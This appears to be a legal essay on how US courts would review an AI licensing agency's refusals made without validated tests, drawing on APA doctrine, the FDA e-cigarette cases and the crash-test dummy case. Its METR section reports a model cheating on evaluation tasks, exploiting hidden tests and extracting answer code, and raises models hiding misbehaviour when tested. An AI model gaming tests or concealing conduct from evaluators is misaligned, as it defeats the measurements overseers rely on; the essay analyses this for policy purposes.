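# Judicial review of AI approval decisions made without validated test criteria

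## How courts review a licensing decision, and what AI tests still lack

A licensing agency decides whether a firm may sell a product or begin an activity. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft designs. The applicant files test results, the agency's staff examine them, and the agency grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. It may later suspend or withdraw the licence. All of this counts as "licensing" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets how federal agencies act and on what grounds courts may set their actions aside. The name Congress gives the document hardly matters, because the definitions in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* cover permits, certificates, approvals and registrations.

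No federal agency has the power to license frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reviewed the existing statutes most likely to provide that power, including the Defense Production Act, and concluded that Congress would have to pass a new one. In 2026 the government did act against two models, when the Pentagon excluded Claude and an export order restricted Fable 5, but it used laws that Congress did not write for approving AI. A new agency would have to grant and refuse licences before anyone had shown that the tests work, and the firms it refused could take it to court.

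### The case for approval before release

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The American version grew out of a disaster in 1937, when a drug company sold a liquid form of a common strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

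In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for treating AI similarly: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly. The third reason bears most directly on approval before release. FDA inspectors retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of the 1937 medicine, but nobody can retrieve a model file that thousands of people have copied. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one option among several and warned against both over-regulation and moving too slowly.

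Under Salvador's scheme, which borrows mainly from the FAA, a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computation must obtain authorisation before training. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. Salvador describes writing a complete and demonstrable list of requirements, and creating reliable experiments for each, as major obstacles. An agency that could not overcome them would still have applications to decide.

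### From refusal to judgment

A developer challenging a refusal would sue under the APA unless the licensing statute set its own procedure for judicial review. It would need a final agency action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow from the decision. A letter of refusal meets both conditions. A staff request for another round of tests probably meets neither, and a court may also decline to review guidance that binds nobody until the agency applies it.

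The developer must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a ruling would likely remedy. A firm that cannot sell its model has such an injury. A citizen who believes that the agency licensed a dangerous model will find standing harder to establish, because courts often turn away people who sue for the public interest without a concrete injury of their own. Wrongful refusals will therefore reach the courts more easily than wrongful approvals.

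A court reviewing a licensing decision normally holds no trial and hears no new expert testimony. Section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code limits the judges to "the whole record" or the parts of it that the parties cite. This administrative record consists of the documents and data the agency had before it when it decided, so a study published a month after a refusal normally can't help either side. An agency that licenses AI would have to include test transcripts and scoring decisions in the record, because judges couldn't check a final score without them.

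If the agency loses, the court may vacate (cancel) the decision, or send it back and leave it in force while the agency reconsiders. Neither outcome gives the developer a licence. Vacating a refusal only revives the application, and the agency may refuse again with better reasons. A court can also temporarily postpone the effect of an agency's action while the case runs. This helps a firm whose licence the agency has just suspended, but postponing a refusal does not create permission to sell.

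Before suspending a license, an agency must give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, unless the licensee acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise (5 U.S.C. § 558). An agency that discovered a dangerous capability in a model already on sale would surely invoke the safety exception.

The agency could not wait long for better tests. Section 558 requires a decision on a licence application "within a reasonable time", and section 706 empowers courts to compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Congress could write a longer deadline into the statute, but without one, an agency that shelved every application until the science was settled could be sued over the delay.

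### What makes a decision arbitrary and capricious

How closely a court reviews a decision depends on what the parties dispute. Judges decide for themselves what the statute means, including whether "risk" covers misuse by criminals. They have not deferred to the agency on such questions since 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. On questions of fact, such as whether the model completed a task, they ask whether the evidence in the record supports the agency's finding. On questions of policy, such as how much risk is too much, they ask whether the agency reasoned its way to its choice, and they may not substitute their own. The Congressional Research Service adds that courts are sometimes particularly deferential to an agency's predictions on scientific or technical matters. This deference is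 the part of the law most favorable to a regulator without validated tests.

For most findings of fact and most policy choices the test is arbitrary-and-capricious review. If Congress required a formal hearing on the record, the court would ask for "substantial evidence" as well. The leading case is *State Farm*, a Supreme Court decision of 1983 on car safety rules. Under it, an agency's decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency

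1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or
4. reached a result so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

The same decision requires a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court may fault an agency for ignoring a less restrictive alternative or for reasoning inconsistently. An agency may still act on poor data if it admits that the data are poor and explains why it is acting anyway.

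An agency must explain its decision at the time it makes it. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a Supreme Court case from the 1940s, judges assess a decision solely on the grounds the agency gave for it. They may not supply a better reason, and the government's lawyers may not add one later in a brief. Congressional Research Service lawyers note that when an agency fails to explain a decision, courts typically remand or invalidate it. This is so even if the agency could have given a good explanation.

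Mark and Scher apply the standard to AI licensing. They say an agency must produce evidence for its evaluation criteria, apply the criteria consistently, and have a reasonable basis for finding that a model failed. The last requirement is the hardest to meet with current tests.

### Why frontier AI tests are not yet validated

A validated test gives repeatable results that track the real-world harm or capability the regulator cares about. The tests that the 1937 medicine passed were probably repeatable enough, but they did not check whether it was poisonous. Frontier AI tests have problems with both requirements, and a measurement from June 2026 shows the problem with repeatability unusually clearly.

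METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure does not describe how long the model can run. METR derives it from a suite of software tasks of different lengths.

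GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks, which is METR's term for exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR treated those runs. The last column below compares METR's estimates with a hypothetical 24-hour limit, which is for illustration and was not set by METR.

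| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | yes |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | no |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none | no |

One can defend any of the three choices. Counting the runs as failures seems fair because a model that steals the answer has not done the work. The case for counting them as successes is that breaking into a hidden test suite takes skill, and a regulator who worries about hacking might well consider it the most informative result. Discarding the runs avoids taking sides but leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure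 it* compared the exercise to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

Even with an agreed scoring rule, the result would remain uncertain. Under METR's standard rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the model could be well below a 24-hour limit or well above it. METR also believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two honest laboratories could give the same model the same tasks and get different results.

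METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but all of it is far below 24 hours, so an agency with that limit could have approved the model on this criterion without worrying about the uncertainty. Imprecision becomes a legal problem when the estimate is close to the limit. It also grows as models approach the longest tasks in the suite, so the measurement is weakest for the models an agency would most want to measure.

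The tests also lack a link to harm. METR's tasks concern software, and a horizon in hours does not give the probability that someone will build a weapon or that a model will escape control. METR did judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Having given up on its own horizon figure, it based that judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Courts are used to reviewing expert judgment with stated reasons, but this judgment does not supply a test that a model passes or fails.

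AI tests are even harder to validate because a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. METR found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. METR writes that whether a model has merely become better at hiding misbehaviour is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

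The record is also a problem because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusion as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency that relied on such a report would need the underlying data in its own files, or a judge might ask how it had checked a summary that the applicant could edit.

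### The example denial

Suppose Congress creates an AI licensing agency and orders it to refuse any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" to public safety. The agency announces in guidance that it will treat a 50% time horizon above 24 hours as an unreasonable risk. The guidance does not cover cheating. The agency chooses guidance because a formal rule can take up to eight months, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of the draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more days for further review.

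In the example denial, a developer applies for a licence with a model whose results match those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agency's staff count the cheating runs as successes, arrive at a score of more than 270 hours, and refuse the licence. Their letter gives little more than the score and the limit. Under METR's standard rule, the same model would have scored 11.3 hours and passed.

The developer's best objection is that the agency never explained its choice of scoring rule, which decided the case. The record contains three estimates, and the model would pass under one of them. METR, which invented the measurement, calls all three unreliable. By ignoring this, the agency appears to have failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Presenting 270 hours as a finding, when METR says that figure is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, also looks like an explanation that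 runs counter to the evidence. If the agency had earlier licensed a competitor after counting its cheating runs as failures, the developer would also argue inconsistency, and would probably win on that alone.

The developer would also challenge the 24-hour limit, asking why the agency chose it over 20 or 40 hours. The statute concerns risk, and the letter cites nothing that connects a day of human software work with danger to the public. The developer could argue that the agency relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider, but I expect a court would treat the problem as a missing explanation, since capability is plainly related to risk. The agency also did not explain why monitoring, or release to a limited group of customers, would not have been enough, although the power to license includes the power to attach such conditions.

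A constitutional claim might follow. Mark and Scher think courts may treat a licence requirement for releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, a system that requires permission before speech. Unless the court finds that such a system regulates without regard to content, it must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must justify each refusal. They expect approval regulation to survive a constitutional challenge, but a limit whose meaning depends on an unpublished scoring rule would not help it.

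The agency could respond that Congress told it to refuse risky models, not to wait for perfect tests, and that any numerical limit will look arbitrary at the edges. It could also argue that a model that hacks its own test has shown the skill and disposition that make it dangerous, so scoring those runs as failures would count its most dangerous behavior in its favor. That argument is reasonable, but under *Chenery* a court can uphold the decision on that ground only if the agency stated it in the letter.

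Much would also depend on where the statute's wording places the burden of proof. "Refuse any model that poses an unreasonable risk" arguably requires the agency to find a risk, and a test that nobody trusts is a poor basis for a finding. If Congress instead told the agency to refuse every model *unless the developer shows* that the risk is reasonable, the agency could write that estimates ranging from 11.3 to over 270 hours don't establish whether it is, and the weakness of the test would count against the applicant.

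## E-cigarettes: licences denied before the evidence standard was settled

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 extended licensing to tobacco and requires the FDA to refuse a new tobacco product unless the manufacturer shows that selling it "would be appropriate for the protection of the public health". In August and September 2021, the agency began refusing flavoured e-cigarettes in large numbers, although it had not finished its rule on what an application should contain. Manufacturers complained that it did not judge their applications the way it had told them it would. The agency won most of the resulting U.S. Supreme Court case, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), which is the closest precedent for an AI licence denied without settled test criteria.

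### The statute and the missing rule

To apply the statutory test, the FDA weighs two effects on the whole population. An e-cigarette may help smokers give up cigarettes, but it may also attract people, many of them teenagers, who would otherwise never have used nicotine. Congress told the agency to consider how likely each effect is but did not say how to weigh one against the other.

Congress said almost as little about evidence. The FDA must rely, where appropriate, on "well-controlled investigations", or on other "valid scientific evidence" that it finds sufficient to evaluate the product. The Supreme Court read this as giving the agency broad discretion over which studies to require. An AI statute that called for "valid evaluations" would leave much the same gap.

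E-cigarettes were already on sale when the FDA brought them under the Act in 2016, so most of them became illegal unless the agency authorised them. The FDA held off enforcement to give manufacturers time to apply, and later tried to extend the grace period to 2022. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued as a public-interest plaintiff. A federal district court heard the case and sped up the whole licensing programme by imposing an earlier deadline, which fell on 9 September 2020 after a postponement for Covid-19.

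The agency proposed its rule in 2019 but did not adopt it until 5 October 2021, more than a year after applications were due and weeks after the first refusals. Until then, manufacturers had to work out the standard from public meetings, a long guidance document of June 2019, enforcement guidance of April 2020 and the proposed rule. The four disputes in the case each concerned a topic from those documents.

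| Topic | What the FDA told applicants | What it did in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | They need not submit any specific type of study; literature reviews were possible but "less robust" | Refused firms that had no randomised trial, longitudinal cohort study or other reliable and robust evidence |
| Comparison | They should compare their product with others, and could choose which if they justified the choice | Demanded proof of a benefit over tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes |
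| Device type | Enforcement would focus on flavoured cartridges, and on any product likely to attract minors | Treated flavour as the danger in every type of device |
| Marketing plans | Plans to keep products from minors were "critical" | Did not evaluate the plans, "for the sake of efficiency" |

A randomised controlled trial assigns people to products by chance and compares the results. A longitudinal cohort study follows the same people over time. Either could show whether smokers who use fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes are more likely to quit than those who use tobacco-flavoured ones.

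### The refusals

More than 500 companies applied for licences covering over 6.5 million products. In August 2021, the FDA issued its first denials to three manufacturers for 55,000 products. The FDA estimated that its first wave of denials affected 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products.

Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, the companies in *Wages*, made bottled liquids for refillable devices, with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry" and "Suicide Bunny Mother's Milk and Cookies". They applied on the last permitted day and submitted a review of existing research that they had funded jointly with similar firms. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which about 83% of respondents said that e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking.

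The FDA reasoned that sweet and fruity flavours posed a greater risk to young people than tobacco flavour did, so a flavoured product had to offer adult smokers an additional benefit that outweighed this risk. Neither company had reliable evidence of such a benefit for its own products. The agency attached to each denial a long technical review of the research on flavours, nicotine and young people.

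### The Fifth Circuit's view that the FDA misled applicants

The companies took their case to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel ruled for the FDA in 2022, but the full court reheard the case and ruled for the companies in *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024). The majority wrote that the agency had sent manufacturers on a "wild goose chase", as quoted in Law360's *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA*.

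The majority thought that the FDA had not given fair notice of the studies and comparisons it would demand, had changed its position on evidence and device type, and had then faulted applicants for relying in good faith on its earlier guidance. It objected most strongly to the FDA's handling of the marketing plans. The FDA's lawyers argued that staff had at least looked at summaries of the plans, but the majority rejected this as a justification invented after the decision. In a footnote, it also suggested that the agency had effectively banned flavoured e-cigarettes without following the procedure the tobacco statute requires.

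Judge Haynes and four colleagues dissented. *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub* (Robinson, 2025) reports that other appeals courts had rejected similar challenges. The same kind of refusal was therefore lawful in most of the country but unlawful in three states.

### The Supreme Court's answer

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment in April 2025. Justice Alito treated the companies' complaints about fairness as a single complaint that the agency had said one thing and done another. He tested it under the change-in-position doctrine, which lets an agency change its position if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives good reasons and considers those who relied on the old position.

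A court first asks whether the agency changed its position. If it did, the court asks whether the agency acknowledged and justified the change. The new policy need not be better than the old one, and the agency normally need not explain it more fully than it would a policy on a new subject. In the standard example, the Federal Communications Commission had treated a single non-literal swear word as permissible, then decided that one such word could be indecent. That was a change because broadcasters had lost a safe harbour. The Court found no comparable change in the FDA's treatment of evidence, comparisons or devices.

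The FDA won on the issue of scientific evidence because its guidance was vague. Justice Alito wrote that it was "hard to find in all this verbiage any specific commitments" about what applicants had to provide. FDA officials had said that no specific study was necessary, but they had also warned that weaker kinds of evidence would need to be rigorous and relevant to the product. Vapetasia's survey was not adequately tied to its own flavours. The companies' literature review hurt their case more, because it concluded that there was too little evidence to determine whether flavours help people stop smoking.

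The companies also had an internal memorandum from July 2021 in which the FDA called the absence of a randomised trial or cohort study a "fatal flaw". A second memorandum, in August, allowed for other kinds of study. The agency withdrew it eight days later, which looked as if it might have revived the first. The FDA told the Court that it had used neither to decide applications. The justices accepted this because courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. An AI developer who suspected that staff had used an unpublished scoring rule would face the same presumption, though test transcripts and scoring sheets in the record might prove that they had, without an inquiry into motives.

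The comparison between flavours was a closer question. The FDA had never explicitly told applicants to compare their products with tobacco-flavoured ones, but the Court called the requirement a "natural consequence" of earlier guidance, which had stressed comparisons between products and the appeal of sweet flavours to the young. It added that the companies' applications discussed how popular different flavours were, which suggested that they had understood the requirement. That inference is generous to the FDA, because a firm can quote a survey showing that adults prefer fruit flavours without realising that it must prove those flavours help more people quit.

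The companies argued that the 2020 guidance had singled out cartridges, whereas they sold bottled e-liquid. The Court replied that the guidance set enforcement priorities and did not commit the FDA to sparing other products. Even if the FDA had changed course, the Court held, it had a good reason, because national survey data showed teenagers moving from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables. The agency could reasonably infer that teenagers were choosing products for their flavour and would switch to flavoured refillable devices too. The companies cited a study in which high-school students' demand for refillable devices had fallen between 2020 and 2021. The Court would not consider the study because it appeared after the companies had applied and was not in the administrative record.

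The companies also could not show serious reliance on the old position. They were in the first wave of decisions under a new power, and the Court contrasted them with an industry that had relied on an agency's policy for decades. An applicant refused in the first years of an AI licensing scheme could not show long reliance either.

Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to Justice Alito's description of an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance". In her view, the FDA had sensibly left applicants some choice of evidence while holding to the statutory test. On either account, an agency that is still working out what evidence it needs may say so, and may become stricter later, as long as it has not promised otherwise. This gives a regulator a reason to keep its guidance vague, which is awkward for applicants who need to know which tests to run.

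### The unread marketing plans

The FDA argued to the Supreme Court that its failure to consider the marketing plans was harmless. It said that after refusing Triton and Vapetasia, it had examined materially the same plans from other manufacturers and had refused those manufacturers too. It did not ask the Court to overturn the finding that it should have considered the plans.

This argument brought two principles into conflict. Under *Chenery*, a court normally sends a flawed decision back rather than supply a better reason for it. But the APA requires courts to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", which in ordinary lawsuits means a harmless mistake does not overturn a judgment.

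The Supreme Court's cases supported different answers on when a court must send a decision back to an agency that made an error. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Court insisted on sending cases back, but mentioned an exception for when the law required the agency to reach the same result. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), it said that courts should apply the same kind of harmless-error rule to agencies as they do in civil cases. Almost any error would send a decision back if the exception in *Calcutt* were the only one, but *Chenery* would have little effect if *Sanders* allowed courts to uphold whatever the agency would have decided anyway.

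The Fifth Circuit had applied *Calcutt* literally. The justices held that this went too far, because a court need not send a decision back to the agency when the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome, as when one finding is unsound among many sound ones. They were also wary of the FDA's position and noted that it had cited no Supreme Court case in which an agency's later decision had made the error in an earlier one harmless. Their caution is justified, because an agency being sued could create evidence that its error was harmless by refusing the next applicant.

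The Court then sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit without settling the standard. A commentator on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, wrote that the Court "mostly punts", and thought it unfair to blame the Fifth Circuit for following *Calcutt*.

An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it asks developers for plans to monitor users and release a model in stages, but its staff stop reading once they see a capability score over the limit. The agency would then have to persuade a court that no plan could have changed its decision, under a standard that the Supreme Court has not defined. The agency would be safer if it read the plans and wrote a paragraph on why they fall short.

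### Must the agency make a rule first?

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have set its criteria by rule before deciding any applications, which is the question that matters most to a new licensing agency. To make a rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to them before adopting a final version, a process called "notice and comment". In its second *Chenery* decision, in 1947, the Court held that agencies may generally develop standards either by rule or case by case, unless Congress says otherwise. The companies argued in passing that both the APA and the tobacco statute required a rule here. The Court declined to decide because it had not agreed to hear that question and the parties had not briefed it properly.

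The Court also did not decide whether refusing a licence without clear notice violates the constitutional right to due process. Outside parties had argued that the statute was too vague and gave the FDA too much lawmaking power, and the Court expressed no view on those arguments either. It assumed, without deciding, that the change-in-position doctrine applies to non-binding guidance, because neither side had argued otherwise. If a later court disagrees, an agency could abandon its guidance without justifying the change under that doctrine.

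*E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that Triton and Vapetasia, back in the Fifth Circuit, asked the full court to hear new arguments on both rulemaking and the marketing plans. The Fifth Circuit took up the rulemaking question in other manufacturers' cases and gave two easily confused answers in the summer of 2026.

In June, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for the FDA in *VDX Distro v. FDA*. The manufacturers had argued that the comparison with tobacco flavour was a "tobacco product standard". Under the tobacco statute, the FDA may adopt such a standard only through notice and comment. According to FDA Law Blog, the judges thought a product standard sets strict limits on what a product may contain or do. They called the comparison "a balancing test, not a ban", and saw it as a way of applying the statute's public-health test.

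In August the Fifth Circuit (2026) decided seven consolidated cases, *NicQuid v. FDA*, and this time the agency lost under the APA. The FDA could still consider comparative evidence. The question, according to Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials Reinforces APA Limits Informal Adjudication*, was whether it could apply the comparison as a binding rule to everyone without first letting the industry comment, and the judges held that it could not. They vacated the denials and told the FDA to "rethink" the standard or readopt it properly, as Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA’s E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) reported.

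A regulator may find this combination difficult. It risks losing for inconsistency if it treats similar applicants differently, but if it refuses them all for the same reason, a court may say it has made a rule without following the procedure. Law360 reported that at an argument in June 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel remarked that the FDA's decision-making "squawks like a rule". The FDA can answer that the second *Chenery* decision lets it develop a standard case by case, and that a standard is useless unless staff apply it consistently. *NicQuid* binds only courts within the Fifth Circuit, and as of early October 2026 the government still had time to ask the Supreme Court to review it.

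Making a rule first would not end the litigation. In February 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the 2021 rule on application contents against a challenge by e-liquid manufacturers, who said the FDA had underestimated the rule's cost to small firms. Seven months later Altria, which owns the NJOY e-cigarette brand, challenged the same rule on different grounds. Its complaint (Altria, 2026) alleged that the FDA faced a backlog of millions of applications and was missing the statute's 180-day deadline for decisions. These are one litigant's claims, but the agency did take almost a year to issue its first denials in 2021. At that speed, an AI developer might have replaced its model before learning whether it was allowed to sell the original.

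### Retailers in Texas and the choice of court

The Fifth Circuit's disagreement with other courts matters more because manufacturers can choose where to sue. The tobacco statute allows "any person adversely affected" by a denial to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., or in the one for the region where that person lives or has its main place of business. R.J. Reynolds Vapor is based in North Carolina, so on its own it would have had to sue in the Fourth Circuit or in Washington, as its lawyers at Jones Day (2025) explain. It instead joined with retailers located in the Fifth Circuit and sued there.

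The government objected that Congress meant for only manufacturers to bring these cases. It pointed out that the FDA does not notify retailers when it refuses an application, and that the tactic defeats the statute's limits on where to sue, the ABA Journal reported. The Supreme Court rejected the objection 7–2 in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* in June 2025. To sue, a person need only have an interest that the statute "arguably" protects. Justice Barrett wrote, in a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA Marketing Denial* (2025), that retailers lose the chance to profit from a refused product, or risk prison if they sell it anyway. The case could therefore proceed in the Fifth Circuit.

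If Congress copied these words into an AI statute, a California developer could look for a reseller in Texas. A software firm that had planned to sell a service built on the refused model would also have a fair claim to be "adversely affected". A company that only wanted to use the model would have a weaker claim, because it would lose no sales of the model and might face no penalty. After *NicQuid*, the choice of court could decide whether an agency's case-by-case standard survives. Congress could prevent this by letting only the applicant sue, or by sending every challenge to one court.

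### How much of this carries over to AI

The FDA had better evidence in 2021 than an AI agency is likely to have, because it had years of data on how young people used e-cigarettes. In the mid-2010s about 2.4 million high-school students had used one in the previous 30 days, and a later estimate for middle and high schools together was 3.6 million. The FDA could also observe teenagers changing devices and keeping their flavours. There is no record of how the public uses an unreleased AI model. An AI agency could extrapolate from models already on sale, much as the FDA extrapolated from disposables to refillable devices. But the FDA was predicting that an established preference would continue, whereas a new model may be dangerous because it can do something that earlier ones could not.

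It also had an obvious comparator in tobacco-flavoured e-liquid. A blueberry e-liquid can be nearly identical to a tobacco-flavoured one except for the flavour, so a well-run trial could attribute a difference in quitting rates to flavour. Two frontier models differ in many ways at once, and the measured gap between them depends on how the test is scored. By METR's estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max if runs that involved cheating count as failures, and at least a hundred times if they count as successes.

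The uncertainty was also narrower in the tobacco case. Scientists already knew how to run a randomised trial, and the manufacturers complained that the FDA had not told them they needed evidence of that quality. A cautious company with enough money and time could have run a trial anyway. An AI developer can't protect itself in the same way, because no frontier AI evaluation yet has the standing of a randomised trial.

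The companies in *Wages* lost on the evidence largely because they had the burden of proof. They had not shown a benefit, and they admitted in their own literature review that the research was inconclusive. The statute in the example denial arguably puts the burden on the agency, so the agency could not assume it would do as well as the FDA did.

Even so, *Wages* weakens one of the developer's possible arguments. The example agency's guidance did not mention cheating, so the agency had not committed to a way of scoring it. The developer would do better to argue that a "50% time horizon" is METR's measurement, that METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, and that the agency adopted the rule along with the measurement. If the guidance cited METR's method, counting cheating as success looks like an unexplained reversal. If it mentioned only a number of hours, a court could find that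 the agency was free to choose its own scoring rule.

*Wages* would not excuse the letter's missing explanation, because in that case the FDA had sent each company a long review of the science. The 24-hour limit would also be vulnerable to challenge in the Fifth Circuit if staff treated it as binding on every applicant, because the agency announced it without notice and comment. In *VDX*, it helped the FDA that its approach was described as a balancing test with no hard lines, but that description would be hard to apply to a rule of refusing every model above 24 hours.

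## Crash-test dummies and airbags: when a court rejects the test itself

Carmakers in the early 1970s challenged a government safety test itself, arguing that it gave unreliable results, whereas the e-cigarette makers did not dispute the value of randomised trials. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the carmakers in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

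### The dummy's neck

Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars. Carmakers certify that their cars meet the standards instead of applying for a licence, and they face penalties if the cars do not comply. Congress required every standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to "be stated in objective terms".

One of these standards, Standard 208, at first required only seat belts, but only about 20 to 30% of occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. NHTSA therefore decided that by August 1975 every new car must have "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. In practice this meant airbags. To test a car, the agency would crash it into a barrier at 30 mph and read the instruments inside a dummy. The car would fail if the dummy's chest decelerated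 at more than 60 times the force of gravity, apart from very brief peaks, or if the load on its upper legs exceeded 1,400 pounds.

The judges accepted the policy. Belts did better in rollovers, while airbags spread the force of a crash over more of the body and worked even if people forgot to buckle up. NHTSA was entitled to choose between them, and it could even require technology that carmakers had not finished developing.

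The test was flawed because a car could pass with one dummy and fail with another, even when both met NHTSA's specifications. The agency had taken those specifications from the Society of Automotive Engineers. They allowed the neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could also meet the chest specification and still record very different decelerations, and the head specification had a similar fault.

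The court said that an objective test must meet three conditions. It must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A rational procedure must demonstrate the result decisively. And compliance must depend on the readings of measuring instruments, not on "the subjective opinions of human beings".

NHTSA never claimed that its dummy met all of this. It argued that the dummy was the best available and promised better specifications later. It also promised not to penalise a carmaker whose own tests showed compliance if the dummies caused the difference from NHTSA's results. The judges called this promise "illusory" because officials would have to make up to three subjective judgments to apply it. The engineers' committee had recorded that the specifications described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

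The court struck down the paragraph that prescribed the dummy and left the rest of Standard 208 in force, but it told NHTSA to postpone the passive-protection deadline until a reasonable time after it had issued new dummy specifications. The majority held that the agency could require carmakers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for testing it at the same time.

Judge Miller dissented from this part of the ruling, which he thought would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives. He read Congress's requirement that the injury limits be objective to mean only that they be measurable. In his view, NHTSA could keep improving the dummy as long as carmakers received the full specifications in reasonable time before the deadline. He also pointed out that the majority's definition would invalidate a rollover test in which an inspector simply checks by eye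 whether the dummy has stayed inside the car.

The ruling delayed the dummy itself only briefly. According to an agency paper by Rhule, NHTSA then developed new specifications and in 1973 created a new part of the federal regulations to hold them.

### An AI evaluation under the same definition

The result of an AI evaluation can depend on the prompt, the scoring and the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. A regulation that set a limit of 24 hours on the 50% time horizon but specified none of these would leave the test underspecified, as the standard did with the dummy's neck. Two laboratories could both follow the regulation yet disagree about whether a model like GPT-5.6 Sol passed, because they scored cheating differently.

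An agency could fix much of this by specifying its test in full. NHTSA had conceded that it could legally "freeze" the dummy's design with blueprints, and an agency reviewing AI could likewise publish the prompts, the scaffolding, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If a model chooses its words partly at random, its results would still vary between runs. But the Sixth Circuit asked NHTSA for new specifications that would "assure comparable results among testing agencies", which suggests that an average over many runs, with a stated margin of error, might be enough.

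The condition about human opinion is harder to meet. Somebody has to decide whether a model cheated on a task, and if staff decide by reading transcripts, the score depends on their judgment. An agency could use another AI model instead, but a court might reasonably ask who had checked that model's grading. Judge Miller's definition would cause less trouble, since hours are plainly measurable.

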